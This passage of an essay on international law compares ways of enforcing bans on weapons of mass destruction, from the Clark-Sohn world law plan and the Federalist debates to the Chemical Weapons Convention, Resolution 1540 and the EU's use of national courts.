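Suppose the Conference has made it an offence to build the weapon, to help knowingly, or to obstruct an inspection, and UN inspectors learn of the forty people in the hidden laboratory. If the government knew nothing about them, their country is not liable and the case is ordinary police work. The UN civil police arrest the forty, probably with help from the local force, and the Attorney-General charges them in the regional court.

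If a minister has been sheltering the laboratory, the Attorney-General can charge the minister too. As Partan pointed out, a government seldom has a single will, so the minister's rivals or an independent judge may be glad to see the case go ahead. The national authorities only have to refrain from stopping a prosecution, rather than start one themselves, and Partan thought it was generally easier to prevent a government from acting than to induce it to act.

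The hardest case is a laboratory that the government itself runs and national police guard. The UN officers have a valid warrant but cannot get in. Everything that distinguishes direct liability from a request to the government exists on paper: a law that binds the forty people, a court to try them and a police force to arrest them. The government now has to resist openly, as Hamilton would have wanted, but it may be willing to do so. The scheme then needs more force than police can provide, and Clark and Sohn held coercion of the state in reserve.

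### Why the plan kept force against states

Baratta explains that the revised Charter allowed economic and military sanctions, with the UN Peace Force as the last resort. Koh (2007), in *Louis B. Sohn*, calls the plan a "criminal law enforcement model" in which the great powers would jointly act as the world's police. The criminal law label fits better than the description of the great powers as police, because the plan would have disarmed them along with every other state, and the Peace Force would have recruited its own soldiers instead of borrowing national contingents. Recruiting soldiers directly met Hamilton's complaint that a union which requisitions its army from the states has no means of coercing them.

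Such a force was to be kept partly because a government might protect its own people from prosecution, and partly because some duties belong to a country as a whole. Clark and Sohn wanted to settle political quarrels as well as punish arms-makers, so they proposed a World Equity Tribunal of fifteen members to recommend solutions to disputes that the International Court of Justice could not decide on legal grounds. A recommendation would become binding if four fifths of the Assembly approved it. If the tribunal moved a border or ordered a withdrawal from territory, a state would have to comply, and convicting its president of defiance would not carry out the ruling.

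Sohn also worried about existing bombs. In a 1955 talk at Harvard, he called for a UN police force with enough atomic weapons to offset any that the big powers might hide from inspectors, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955). He said inspectors could control future production. Past production was harder to control, since a government that had left a few bombs out of its declared stockpile could defy any court.

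Clark and Sohn in effect answered Hamilton's warning about using force on member states by proposing to change the balance of strength. In a disarmed world, the central authority would have the kind of advantage over every member that Holland had over the smaller Dutch provinces. In the earlier calculation, disarmament lowers the cost of acting, C, and raises the probability of success, p, so a threat against a government becomes believable.

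The whole plan therefore depends on disarmament succeeding first. During the ten-year transition the great powers would still have large armies, the Peace Force would still be growing, and a prosecutor who wanted a Soviet or American official would be in much the same position as Baruch's unnamed court. If a country secretly kept some of its bombs, that position could last indefinitely. A Peace Force with its own atomic weapons might deter such a country from using its bombs, but it could hardly use those weapons to arrest forty people in a laboratory.

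Lehman (1958), in *World Peace Through World Law*, a hostile review in the *Louisiana Law Review*, attacked a more basic assumption of the plan. Clark and Sohn held that peace needs the same institutions that keep order inside a country. Lehman agreed, but argued that those institutions work because people within a country already share enough values to accept them. He thought the world had no such consensus and that diplomats would have to create it. In his view, high tension between nations caused large armaments, not the reverse, so disarmament would follow from peaceful relations and could not produce them. He added that complete submission on armaments would amount to destroying the state.

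The point about consent is serious for a plan that relies on trials. Without the local judges and magistrates that Hamilton counted on, a UN marshal would need soldiers for every arrest, and there would be little difference between a coercion of law and a coercion of arms. But Lehman asked for more agreement than a ban on a few weapons seems to need. People who disagree about justice and the common good may still all want to survive, and Clark and Sohn relied on that shared interest.

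Events in the next few years partly supported each side. In September 1961, American and Soviet negotiators issued the McCloy-Zorin agreement, a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament. It included a UN peace force and inspection free of any veto, so high Cold War tension had not prevented agreement on paper. But the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War followed, and governments deployed intercontinental missiles instead of disarming. Baratta, who is sympathetic to world federation, blames the insecurity and nationalist habits of a world without order, an explanation close to Lehman's.

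### What Sohn thought possible without world law

Sohn thought that enforcement could begin before there was a world legislature. In *Adjudication and Enforcement in Arms Control*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Sohn (1960) asked how much courts could do if nations had agreed on some measures of disarmament and inspection but had not accepted a complete system of world law. The essay appeared in the same year as the second edition of the Charter revision, but it gives individuals a much smaller role than the revision does.

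An International Disarmament Organization would run the inspections. If it found a person or company doing forbidden work, it would first ask the state concerned to stop the activity and punish those responsible. National police would make the arrest and a national court would hold the trial. The international authorities would step in only if the state did nothing or did too little. Sohn wanted to avoid implying that a government is directly responsible for every violation in its territory, and he wanted penalties to rise slowly from minor to major.

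His most original proposal was to let the Organization appeal national verdicts to an international tribunal. It could do so, for example, if a national court acquitted the forty because it read the treaty more narrowly than the inspectors did, or convicted them but gave them a token sentence. The tribunal's final judgment would have the same force inside the country as a decision of the local courts. If the tribunal imposed a fine, officials in other countries could also collect it from any property the defendant owned there, even if the defendant's own government did nothing. But a fine is a small penalty for building a weapon of mass destruction, and collecting it abroad would be impossible if the defendant had no foreign assets.

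The appeal would also conflict with some legal systems. American constitutional law does not normally let a prosecutor appeal against an acquittal, and Clark and Sohn's own bill of rights protected people from a second trial for the same offence. Sohn does not address this conflict in his essay.

Sohn relied on national courts for punishment even though he did not trust them with inspection. Some searches would need a judge's approval, and some emergencies would need a judge on the spot. National courts could have done this work, with appeals to an international court, but he thought neither bloc was likely to trust the other's judges. He suggested eight regional courts instead, each with three judges from outside the region. An appeal tribunal of nine would sit above them, with three judges from the West, three from Communist countries and three from neutral ones. He also considered sending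 appeals to the International Court of Justice, which already had a reputation for impartiality, but only two of its fifteen judges then came from Communist countries.

Individuals would have had rights in these courts as well as duties. The owner of a factory could appeal if the Organization refused a licence or wrongly classed his stock as war material, and could claim compensation if an inspector gave away an industrial secret. The tribunal could allow inspections beyond the agreed quota only if it was shown reasonable cause to suspect forbidden activity. A private person could ask for an injunction to stop inspectors who were about to exceed their powers. Sohn's model was the Court of Justice of the European Communities.

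Sohn expected some violations by states to result from negligence or from subordinate officials acting improperly, and in those cases he would give the government a fixed period to put matters right. For a major violation by the state, or a dangerous pattern of private violations that it left unpunished, he proposed sanctions rather than trials. Other countries could cut off aid, loan payments and trade, and freeze the assets of the state and its citizens. He thought sanctions would be enough against a small country without powerful friends, and probably against fairly large ones if both superpowers went along, but they would not work against a superpower.

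Sohn's only means of enforcing the ban against a superpower was the threat to cancel the treaty. Once the tribunal agreed that the conditions for withdrawal were met, the other parties would rearm enough to restore the balance. In an emergency, they could start before it ruled. This threat has an advantage over Hamilton's marching army, because the countries making it would want to carry it out for their own safety. But carrying it out would end the ban, and would protect those countries only if matching the violator's weapons made them safer.

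If the forty work for themselves, they face trial under both of Sohn's schemes, though under the 1960 one the trial begins in their own country's courts. If they work for their government, the draft treaty provides a prosecutor, a court and a police force to deal with them personally, while the 1960 essay provides sanctions against their country but no way to try the forty themselves. In the essay, Sohn kept personal liability only for cases in which the state would cooperate or at least respect an appeal. This scheme is closer to the official American and Soviet drafts of 1962, which left punishment to each state, than to Sohn's own book, although neither of those drafts included the appeal.

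### What current proposals keep

Koh, who studied under Sohn, writes that the Cold War frustrated the larger plan almost as soon as it was drafted, and that Sohn adapted and spent the following decades helping to realize parts of it. One part was a permanent criminal court. Sohn called such a court the most logical way to punish people responsible for aggression in his introduction to *An International Criminal Court*, a collection of documents by the former Nuremberg prosecutor Benjamin Ferencz. Governments agreed to create one in 1998. The crimes it covers are much closer to Kelsen's list than to Clark and Sohn's, since they include aggression and war crimes but not building a forbidden weapon.

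The Second United Nations Charter is the most direct successor to Clark and Sohn's Charter revision. Like theirs, it rewrites the whole Charter instead of proposing single amendments. The Global Governance Forum, a group led by the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, published it in September 2024, just before the UN's Summit of the Future, and followed it with *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter* as the second stage of the project.

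The Global Governance Forum's proposal is more cautious about courts than Clark and Sohn's, which kept the International Court of Justice but added other courts to try individuals. The Forum's *Statute of The International Court of Justice* (2024) also keeps the Court as the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, with its present judges and its present procedures except where the new texts change them. That Court hears disputes between states. Sohn noted in 1960 that private parties could not appear before it unless governments amended its statute, and that this would be difficult because of the tradition behind the rule.

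*Strengthening the International Rule of Law*, a chapter by Lopez-Claros and two colleagues, opens with a quotation from Kelsen and calls for binding adjudication and the systematic peaceful settlement of disputes. Ranney's middle course has the same emphasis but adds a peace force. These reformers have kept Kelsen's demand that states submit their disputes to a court, and much of the earlier concern with having a force to back it. They give less attention to the part of the Clark-Sohn plan that dealt with individuals, under which a world body could make it a crime to build a weapon and use its own police to arrest the builders.

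## The case for binding only states

Some people who want a ban on war or on a weapon think it should bind only states, with each state answerable for whatever happens on its territory. They may distrust governments, but they think a world authority with power over individuals would be more dangerous, less useful or less legitimate than one that deals only with states.

An objection to world government helps to choose between the two designs only if it is weaker when the authority commands governments instead of people. Many familiar objections fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tyranny argument, citing Kant and Kenneth Waltz, that a world government could make humanity serve its interests and provoke endless civil wars. It also describes Michael Walzer's worry that such a government would obliterate distinct cultures. But a central body with an overwhelming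 army could do all this while giving orders only to governments.

### Absorbing the governments in between

Hamilton's Anti-Federalist opponents thought that a union with power over individuals would absorb its member states. One of the ablest wrote in New York as Brutus, and historians still disagree about who he was. In *Brutus I*, published six weeks before Hamilton's No. 15, he expected the new federal courts to overshadow the state courts and gradually take over their work. Congress could make any law "necessary and proper" to its powers, and federal law would override state law, so Congress might cancel a state tax that interfered with a federal one and leave the state with no income. Brutus thought that everyone who holds power tries to increase it, so Congress would want to be rid of the states as "a clog upon the wheels".

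Much of this depends on how broad the powers of Congress were. In *An Additional Number of Letters to the Republican* (1788), Federal Farmer distinguished how much power a union has from how it uses that power, and objected to the second. A requisition from Congress requires a state legislature to meet, pass a law and appoint collectors, so the union cannot do without the states. If Congress taxes people directly, it can carry on even if the state legislatures "should not meet for years together", and thousands of officials who owe their jobs to the union replace thousands who owe them to a state. In *Federal Farmer 18*, he added that the union could go on like this for ages, with the legislatures meeting only to choose senators and appoint electors, so the states would lose their importance without anyone having to abolish them.

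Luther Martin, Maryland's attorney general, argued against the plan as a delegate to the Constitutional Convention. In *Genuine Information* (1788), he reported the objection that Americans as individuals were already subject to their state governments. The objectors held that the delegates' job was to design a government over thirteen states, and that a plan addressed to individuals would suit only people who had no government.

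Hamilton replied in *Federalist No. 17* that the states were more likely to encroach on the union. He wrote that people feel closer to the government near them, and that the states would run the ordinary courts that protect life and property. In No. 46, Madison calculated that the union could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, against state militias totaling nearly half a million.

Both sides turned out to be partly right. Hamilton said the union would never want to supervise agriculture, but the federal government has had a department for it since 1862 and now spends more than all the states together. Yet the states and their local governments still run most of the country's police forces, criminal courts and prisons.

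The American record does not show that power over individuals is enough to make a central government absorb its member states. Congress already had such power in a few matters under the Articles of Confederation, and the states still neglected its requisitions. World federalists therefore asked for narrow powers. Finletter (1948), an American lawyer, wanted to turn the United Nations into a "limited world government" and said that a world war was otherwise inevitable. Governments never made the change, and the war has not come, which counts a little in favour of ordinary treaties. A world prosecutor who dealt with only one weapon would leave national governments in control of their taxes, schools and nearly all of their criminal law.

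The danger comes from the power to add offences, which Clark and Sohn would have given to their General Conference. Brutus's argument is still a reason to prefer a fixed list like Baruch's, but it doesn't show that the list should contain only offences by states.

### What the Federal Farmer conceded

The Federal Farmer also defended the record of requisitions. By his count, Congress had asked for about $36 million in money and soldiers' bounties over ten years, and the states had supplied about $24 million. That two-thirds rate is higher than the Treasury Board's figures show for 1782 to 1786, partly because he included the war years. He blamed much of the shortfall on the collapse of paper money, and asked whether the states had collected their own direct taxes any more fully. The question was fair, because Hamilton needed to show that direct taxation works better than requisitions, not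 just that requisitions worked badly.

But the Federal Farmer agreed with Hamilton that using force on a state "may often produce a war". He proposed that the union first send requisitions to the states, then collect the money itself, with interest, from the people of any state that failed to pay within a reasonable time. The union would lose this power if legislatures representing a majority of the people formally rejected the demand.

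His rule would give the government of the forty people in the hidden laboratory a deadline to close it. World officers could act against the forty only after that deadline passed. So one of the most careful opponents of Hamilton's design gave up the states-only principle for cases where a state defaults. He also assumed that the problem was "mere neglect", which would be wrong if the government ran the laboratory itself.

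### Weapons programmes as collective acts

War requires an organised government, and so do most large weapons programmes. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Treating such a programme as 130,000 separate offences would be odd, because the government supplied the money, the land and the chain of command, and could replace almost anyone who left.

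Hermann Jahrreiss, a German law professor, argued for the defence at Nuremberg that war was an act of state, for which existing law did not allow other states to punish individuals. The judges answered that people, not abstract entities, commit crimes against international law.

Kelsen answered more fully that an act of state is always the act of some person, which the law attributes to the state. Likewise, he argued, a state's duty is ultimately a duty on the individuals its own law designates to perform it, so international law can designate them itself. This argument refutes the idea that only a collective can break the law, but it leaves a practical difficulty, because a convicted minister's successor takes over the factories and the bombs.

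A government can replace people who refuse more easily when many others can do the job. Suppose a weapons laboratory needs forty skilled people, and fear of a world court makes nine in ten of those qualified refuse. A country with 1,000 qualified people still has a hundred who are willing, which is more than enough. A country with 200 has only twenty, so the laboratory cannot open. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that personal liability is more useful against programmes that need rare skills than against ministers and generals, whom a government can replace easily.

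The collective-acts argument establishes that a ban must bind states. Convicting individuals does not eliminate a stockpile, and a government still has to order its destruction, stop the funding and open the sites. But the argument is not a reason to exempt the individuals involved, which is why Clark and Sohn wrote duties for both. It also applies less to weapons that need fewer people and less money.

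### Police, courts and records

A national government knows who owns a building and what its occupants have imported. It can obtain a warrant and send officers the same day. A new world agency would have none of these advantages. The Federal Farmer noted a similar advantage of requisitions, which left the detailed work to officials already in place.

Control over territory can also justify holding a state responsible for what happens there. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania liable in the *Corfu Channel* case without finding out who had laid the mines. The judges said that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew of everything done there. But they let Britain rely on inference, because that control makes it hard for outsiders to get direct proof,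 and they concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. A prosecutor who had to identify and convict the minelayers would probably have failed. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

This is a good argument for having governments do most of the enforcement, but they can do that even if individuals are liable. Police regularly arrest people whom foreign courts want to try, and Hamilton and Sohn both counted on help from local officers. Binding the state also achieves little where a government has lost control of part of its territory. If the government is sheltering the laboratory, the world authority cannot rely on that government's police or records. It then needs its own officers or automated surveillance, either of which would make it more intrusive.

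### Opposite orders from two authorities

*Luther Martin's Letter on the Federal Convention of 1787*, the full text of his report to the Maryland legislature, argues that ordinary citizens would be trapped if the union and a state ever fought. A citizen who took up arms for the state would commit treason against the United States, and one who joined the union would commit treason against the state. Martin wanted a clause to protect anyone who acted on a state's authority from a charge of treason. The two governments would then have fought under the laws of war, as separate nations do. The Convention did not adopt the clause.

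*Of Sovereignty and Federalism* (Amar, 1987) describes a more general version of the worry. In the conventional British view, every political society needs one final and unlimited power, and a nation with two sovereigns would be like a person with two heads. The Federalists replied that the people are sovereign, and that they give limited powers to two governments, each with a motive to catch the other breaking the rules. In principle, then, citizens do not serve two masters, because both governments answer to the same constitution.

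That reply works only if everyone accepts the same constitution and the same judge of what it means. Americans disagreed about whether the sovereign people were those of each state or those of the whole union, and as Amar recounts, the dispute ended in the Civil War. People in every seceding state then faced Martin's dilemma. The Union generally treated captured Confederate soldiers as prisoners of war. It indicted Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, for treason but never tried him, and in December 1868 President Andrew Johnson pardoned everyone who had taken part in the rebellion. In practice, the government came close to applying the clause the Convention had left out.

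A physicist whose government orders her to work in the laboratory is in a similar position. She may face a world court if she obeys, and prison at home or worse if she refuses. The "moral choice" condition in the Nuremberg Principles protects her if she obeys out of fear, but not if she refuses. Kelsen held that national and international law form a single system, so in his view her case has a correct legal answer, but that answer does not protect her if her jailers reject it.

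The forty face no such conflict when they are working for themselves, since their own government wants them to stop. They face it when the government runs the laboratory, which is the case that direct liability is supposed to handle better than the other designs. The divided-loyalty argument therefore still applies, but mainly to junior staff. It is much weaker for a minister who gives the order, because nobody forces the minister to choose between two commands. A law could apply only to people who direct the work or can safely refuse it, much as the International Law Commission confined the crime of aggressive war to high-ranking people. It could also offer asylum to those who quit.

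### Law without a community

The American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was probably the most influential critic of the world federalists. In his 1946 essay *The Myth of World Government*, which Lovin discusses in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr wrote that human communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before anyone deliberately redesigned them. He also observed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian.

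Niebuhr developed the objection in *The Illusion of World Government*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He argued mainly that people cannot create a government by decree where there is no community, except by tyranny, and that a government has only a limited ability to create the community it lacks. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers because most people accept the law, but they cannot hold together a society that has split. The American states had already fought a war side by side when they adopted their Constitution.

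He looked for comparable ties across the world and found economic interdependence, some sense of moral obligation, and the fear of atomic war, but he thought all of them too weak. He argued that peoples had often united out of fear of a common enemy but had never formed a community because they feared one another. This is a serious problem for Clark and Sohn, who relied on that mutual fear.

Niebuhr objected to any world government, but his point is stronger against one that binds individuals. A treaty between states can last as long as the governments see some advantage in it. A world criminal law also needs police officers, judges and neighbours to accept that a distant court may imprison someone from their own town. Mutual fear did produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but that treaty binds states.

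Reves thought the common law came first, but many of the unions he had in mind began with conquest, so they are no model for a voluntary treaty. A better reply is that a small amount of law needs only a small amount of community. Niebuhr himself suggested in 1946 that America might hand its knowledge of the atomic bomb to "some kind of world judicatory". Scheuerman writes in *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists* that Niebuhr and other realists of his generation thought a global democracy would need a mature society across borders, but did not reject far-reaching reform. Craig (2008) writes in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* that around 1960 Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, another leading realist, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though the difficulty was how to get one.

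The community argument is very strong against the Chicago committee's world republic. Like Lehman's similar objection, it is weaker against a short criminal law on one kind of weapon. But even that law needs acceptance in the country where the laboratory is, and acceptance is least likely in a hostile great power.

### Consent

In the legal tradition, treaty duties normally fall on states because states agree to them. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that the rules binding states come from their own free will. In 1788 the Anti-Federalist A Farmer compared states joining a union to individuals who give up part of their natural liberty in return for society's protection. On this account the state is the contracting party, and its citizens take part through their own government. The arrangement often works. In his 1975 address *Reflections on War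 and Peace, Collective Security, and the Snapping Hounds*, former American secretary of state Dean Rusk said that governments comply with the overwhelming majority of treaties.

Individuals have had a much weaker position than states in international law. An essay in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* describes the individual as an "object" of the law, who must obey it but has no international means of redress. Some people have tried to sue in the World Court at The Hague anyway, without success. It seems unfair to impose duties on people who can neither choose the lawmakers nor bring a case. Clark and Sohn's bill of rights would have partly answered this objection.

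A world assembly would give people little say in the laws that bound them. The Anti-Federalist writer known as the Federal Farmer wanted to keep the controlling power where the people are "substantially collected by their representatives", and he thought Congress would offer only a shadow of representation. The US Constitution allowed at most one member of the House for every 30,000 people. A world assembly of 1,000 members would have one for about every eight million.

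Consent is a weaker basis for state duties where the government is a dictatorship, since the ruler's signature is weak evidence of what the people would accept. The tradition also does not forbid individual liability. In a 1928 case about railway officials in Danzig, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a treaty does not ordinarily create rights and duties for private persons, but can do so if the parties intend it. If states may bind themselves by consent, they may also consent to a court that tries their citizens.

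The consent argument does rule out a world body that creates new crimes without the approval of national parliaments, and a court that claims authority over people whose country never joined. Listing the offences in the treaty solves the first problem. The second is harder to solve for a law meant to apply everywhere, but binding only states does not solve it either, because a government that refuses to sign is not bound.

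## The middle position: states that must punish their own violators

Most modern weapons treaties use national implementation, in which each government must punish its own violators. This approach still relies on the consent of governments and uses existing police and courts.

The American and Soviet disarmament plans of 1962 both required states to punish their own violators. The American outline divided disarmament into three stages. In the second, countries would reduce their nuclear weapons and pass laws binding individuals. In the third, they would eliminate the weapons. The third stage could not begin until countries had done everything due in the second, so each would have criminal laws in place before it gave up its last nuclear weapons. A Control Council could approve new rules of conduct related to disarmament, but a majority of the parties could reject a rule within three months,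 and any party could opt out within a year after that.

Besides its rule on rebuilding nuclear weapons, the Soviet draft required laws against military training and citizens' service in foreign armies. Partan noted that it did not clearly require that breaking those laws be a criminal offence.

### Laws that a government will not use against itself

A government normally decides whom to prosecute, so Partan asked whether national enforcement might control only conduct that the government already opposed. Louis Henkin had thought so. He expected that the United States would hardly prosecute someone who broke the ban in collusion with its own authorities, even if the ban was still part of its criminal law. He also thought it would not let other countries punish acts that reflected its highest policy.

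Partan accepted this for a government that had firmly decided to cheat. But where officials were still divided, he thought a prosecutor or judge with a criminal statute to apply might stop a violation before it became settled policy. That depended on whether the courts or the legislature could make the executive act if it stopped enforcing the law, and whether the executive or the courts could go on applying the treaty if the legislature repealed the law. Courts that depend on the executive would be little use against it. Partan answered these questions only for the United States, and warned that nobody should rely on national enforcement worldwide without a similar study of every other relevant country.

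In the United States, the weak point was Congress's power to override treaties. American courts apply some treaties, called self-executing, directly without a separate statute. But a later conflicting act of Congress overrides even those treaties at home, although the country is still in breach of its promise to other states. Wallace McClure of Duke University's Rule of Law Research Center argued that one party should not be able to undo a law that two peoples had made together. Partan thought judges might accept this argument for a disarmament treaty, but he recommended a constitutional amendment as safer.

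The Supreme Court later moved further from McClure's position. The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom the police had not told of their right to consular help. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this judgment did not bind American courts because Congress had not made it part of domestic law. It also held that the President could not order the states to obey the judgment. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August.

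Partan also considered giving international officials access to national courts. If a factory owner kept out the inspectors and federal officials declined to act, the inspectors could ask a federal judge for an order themselves. The commission that manages waters shared by the United States and Canada was a precedent, since it can ask American courts to compel witnesses to appear. He thought the Constitution would even let an international official begin a criminal prosecution, although only the Attorney General had ever controlled federal prosecutions. The accused would keep every constitutional protection, since the court and the law would both be American.

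This arrangement would meet much of Hamilton's demand for officers on the spot, because a local judge would send a local marshal to the factory. It would still fail if the executive told the marshal to stay away and the marshal obeyed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not go this far, the American government has to ask the judge for a warrant when an American company refuses entry to inspectors.

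National punishment also has a diplomatic use. When inspectors find a violation, other countries may suspect that the agreement is collapsing. Partan thought they might treat the matter as closed if the government promptly punished those responsible and undid the damage. But the laws and procedures would have to exist beforehand, because the legislature might not be able to pass them quickly enough during a crisis.

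### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the most developed working example. Article VII requires each state to forbid people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, with criminal penalties for violations. The criminal law must also cover the state's nationals abroad, so a chemist cannot escape it by making nerve gas in another country. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that governments must also ensure that people produce, transfer and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. The convention lets each country decide the length of prison sentences and creates no international criminal court.

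The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, checks each party's laws for seven basic measures, including definitions, prohibitions, penalties and the rule on nationals abroad. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 130 of the 193 parties had laws covering all seven by 31 July 2025. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had passed no law or not reported one. The number of parties with complete laws has grown by about two a year since 2013, when it was 107. At that pace the remaining 63 would not finish until the late 2050s.

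Governments reported these figures themselves. Only nine of the 27 without reported legislation answered the OPCW's request for information in 2025. Twenty-five of the 27 had at some point told the OPCW that they were drafting a law, but some drafts have been stuck for years. Hamilton described this quiet failure. A group looking for a place to make chemical weapons needs only one such country, although many of them may lack the equipment and suppliers it would also need.

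National laws also fall behind when the treaty changes. In November 2019 the parties added new chemicals, including the Novichok nerve agents, to the treaty's most restricted list, and the change bound every party from June 2020. Five years later, according to the OPCW, 82 countries had updated their laws or did not need to, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not made the change or not said whether they had. A law that bans any poison made as a weapon would still cover a Novichok, but a country's licensing and export rules may not list it.

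When a country has a complete law, the main difficulty may be deciding what the law covers. Federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania used the American statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, giving the woman a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly intended to cover such an ordinary local crime. The result was sensible, but a national court had in effect decided the scope of a worldwide ban, without the appeal to an international tribunal that Sohn had proposed in 1960.

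The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996) argued, before the United States joined the treaty, that international law has no enforcement power of its own and depends on how committed individual states are to punishing offenders. That is still true of the treaty's criminal provisions. Because of the treaty, most countries now have a law under which they can try a private person who makes chemical weapons, but each country decides whether to prosecute.

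### Resolution 1540 and the Khan network

A treaty does not bind a government that refuses to join it. For private weapons programmes, the Security Council largely closed this gap in 2004, shortly after the exposure of a private market in nuclear technology.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. He later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of companies and middlemen in several countries. One factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya, and in October 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying them. Malaysian police cleared the factory, whose owners denied knowing what the parts were for. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010.

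Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's permission. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for about five years but never tried him or let foreign investigators question him.

President George W. Bush had already asked the United Nations in September 2003 for a resolution making it a crime for private groups to spread such weapons. The five permanent members then discussed an American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes how the proposal narrowed from a broad initiative against proliferation to a code of conduct that all five could accept.

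The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to pass and enforce laws against private work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must cover making, acquiring, possessing, transporting and using the weapons, as well as attempting, financing or assisting any of these. States must also account for dangerous materials, guard them and control their export. The resolution binds all UN members, including those that never joined the weapons treaties, because the Council acted under its powers to deal with threats to peace. Chatham House concluded in a legal briefing that states must treat such a resolution as valid unless a court such as the International Court of Justice takes up the question. Some governments complained that fifteen countries were making law for everyone else, which is a fair objection if a state's duties depend on its consent.

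The resolution applies only to "non-State actors", which the UN Security Council defined as people or bodies not acting under any state's lawful authority. The resolution therefore does not cover a scientist who works legally in a government weapons laboratory. The permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, did not criminalize their own weapons staff's work. The definition could still cover people whom a minister shelters without the legal power to do so, though their own state would normally decide what was lawful.

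Khan was the kind of private dealer the resolution describes if he told the truth on television, but he may not have been if officials had approved his sales. Either way, it was up to Pakistan to decide his punishment, and it pardoned him. The resolution was adopted less than three months later, too late to apply to that decision, and in any case it does not forbid pardons or give anyone the power to overrule one.

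The 1540 Committee (2025), which follows up on the resolution for the Council, said that 185 states had sent it at least one report on their measures and eight had not. A report is much easier to produce than a working system of export controls, so this near-complete total is weak evidence of enforcement. The committee depends mainly on persuasion and advice. *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 26 outreach events since August 2025 and the committee's first technical guide to export controls, which is voluntary.

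### A crime that any country could try

In the 1990s the biologist Matthew Meselson of Harvard and the chemist Julian Perry Robinson of Sussex worked with international lawyers on a treaty to deal with offenders whose own governments protect them. Their Harvard-Sussex draft convention would make it a crime under international law to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or to knowingly give substantial help in doing so. It would apply to anyone, whatever their official position, and neither a superior's order nor permission under national law would be a defence.

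The draft borrows its enforcement method from the treaties on aircraft hijacking and creates no world court or police. A country that finds a suspect on its territory must prosecute or extradite them, even if the suspect is a foreigner and committed the offence elsewhere. If the forty people in the hidden laboratory worked for their own government, any of them who went to a conference in another member country could be arrested there.

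This comes close to direct liability without requiring governments to give power to a world prosecutor. A pardon at home also would not protect an offender from the courts of other countries. But the approach reaches only people who travel, and a small country might hesitate to arrest an official from a powerful one. Governments have not adopted the draft, and the treaties in force still leave the choice mainly to the offender's own state and the state where the offence took place.

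### How the European Union uses national courts

The European Union relies on its members' governments to carry out most of its law, but individuals can take those governments to their own courts for breaking it. The system began with a dispute about glue. The Dutch company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical used in making it from West Germany, and the Dutch customs charged 8 percent duty instead of the earlier 3 percent. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community forbade members to increase duties on one another's goods. Three governments told the Community's Court of Justice that only the European Commission or another member state could bring such a breach before it. The Court disagreed in 1963, and later judgments filled in the rest of the system. It now works as follows:

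1. A person can rely on a treaty rule in a national court if the rule is clear and unconditional, even if parliament has not copied it into national law. Lawyers call this direct effect, and it comes from *Van Gend en Loos* itself.
2. The European rule prevails over a conflicting national law, including one passed later. The Court established this primacy in *Costa v ENEL* (1964), a case about an Italian electricity bill.
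3. A national judge who is unsure what the European rule means can ask the Court of Justice, and the highest national courts normally must. The Court explains the rule and sends the case back.
4. The national judge then has to disregard the conflicting law at once, without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to remove it, as the Court held in *Simmenthal* (1978).
5. If the government has failed to pass a law that the Union requires, people who lose by the failure may be able to claim damages from the state. This comes from *Francovich* (1991), which concerned Italian workers whose bankrupt employers owed them wages.

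Primacy is the opposite of the American rule that worried Partan. The possibility of damages also makes it more costly for a legislature to do nothing, and the Commission can ask the Court to fine a member state. In *Van Gend en Loos* the law bound the government, but a private company brought the case and a Dutch court decided it. The Dutch government could have kept the money only by defying its own judges as well as a distant court.

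The method is harder to use against a secret laboratory. The importer knew what it had overpaid and wanted it back, but outsiders do not know the laboratory exists, and most people inside have no reason to sue, though a dismissed chemist might. People also cannot be convicted under European law by this route alone. In *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987), the Court held that a directive, a law that tells members what result to achieve, cannot create or increase anyone's criminal liability unless a national law puts it into effect. Under such rules, a judge might order a government to close the laboratory but could not imprison the forty if parliament had never made their work a crime.

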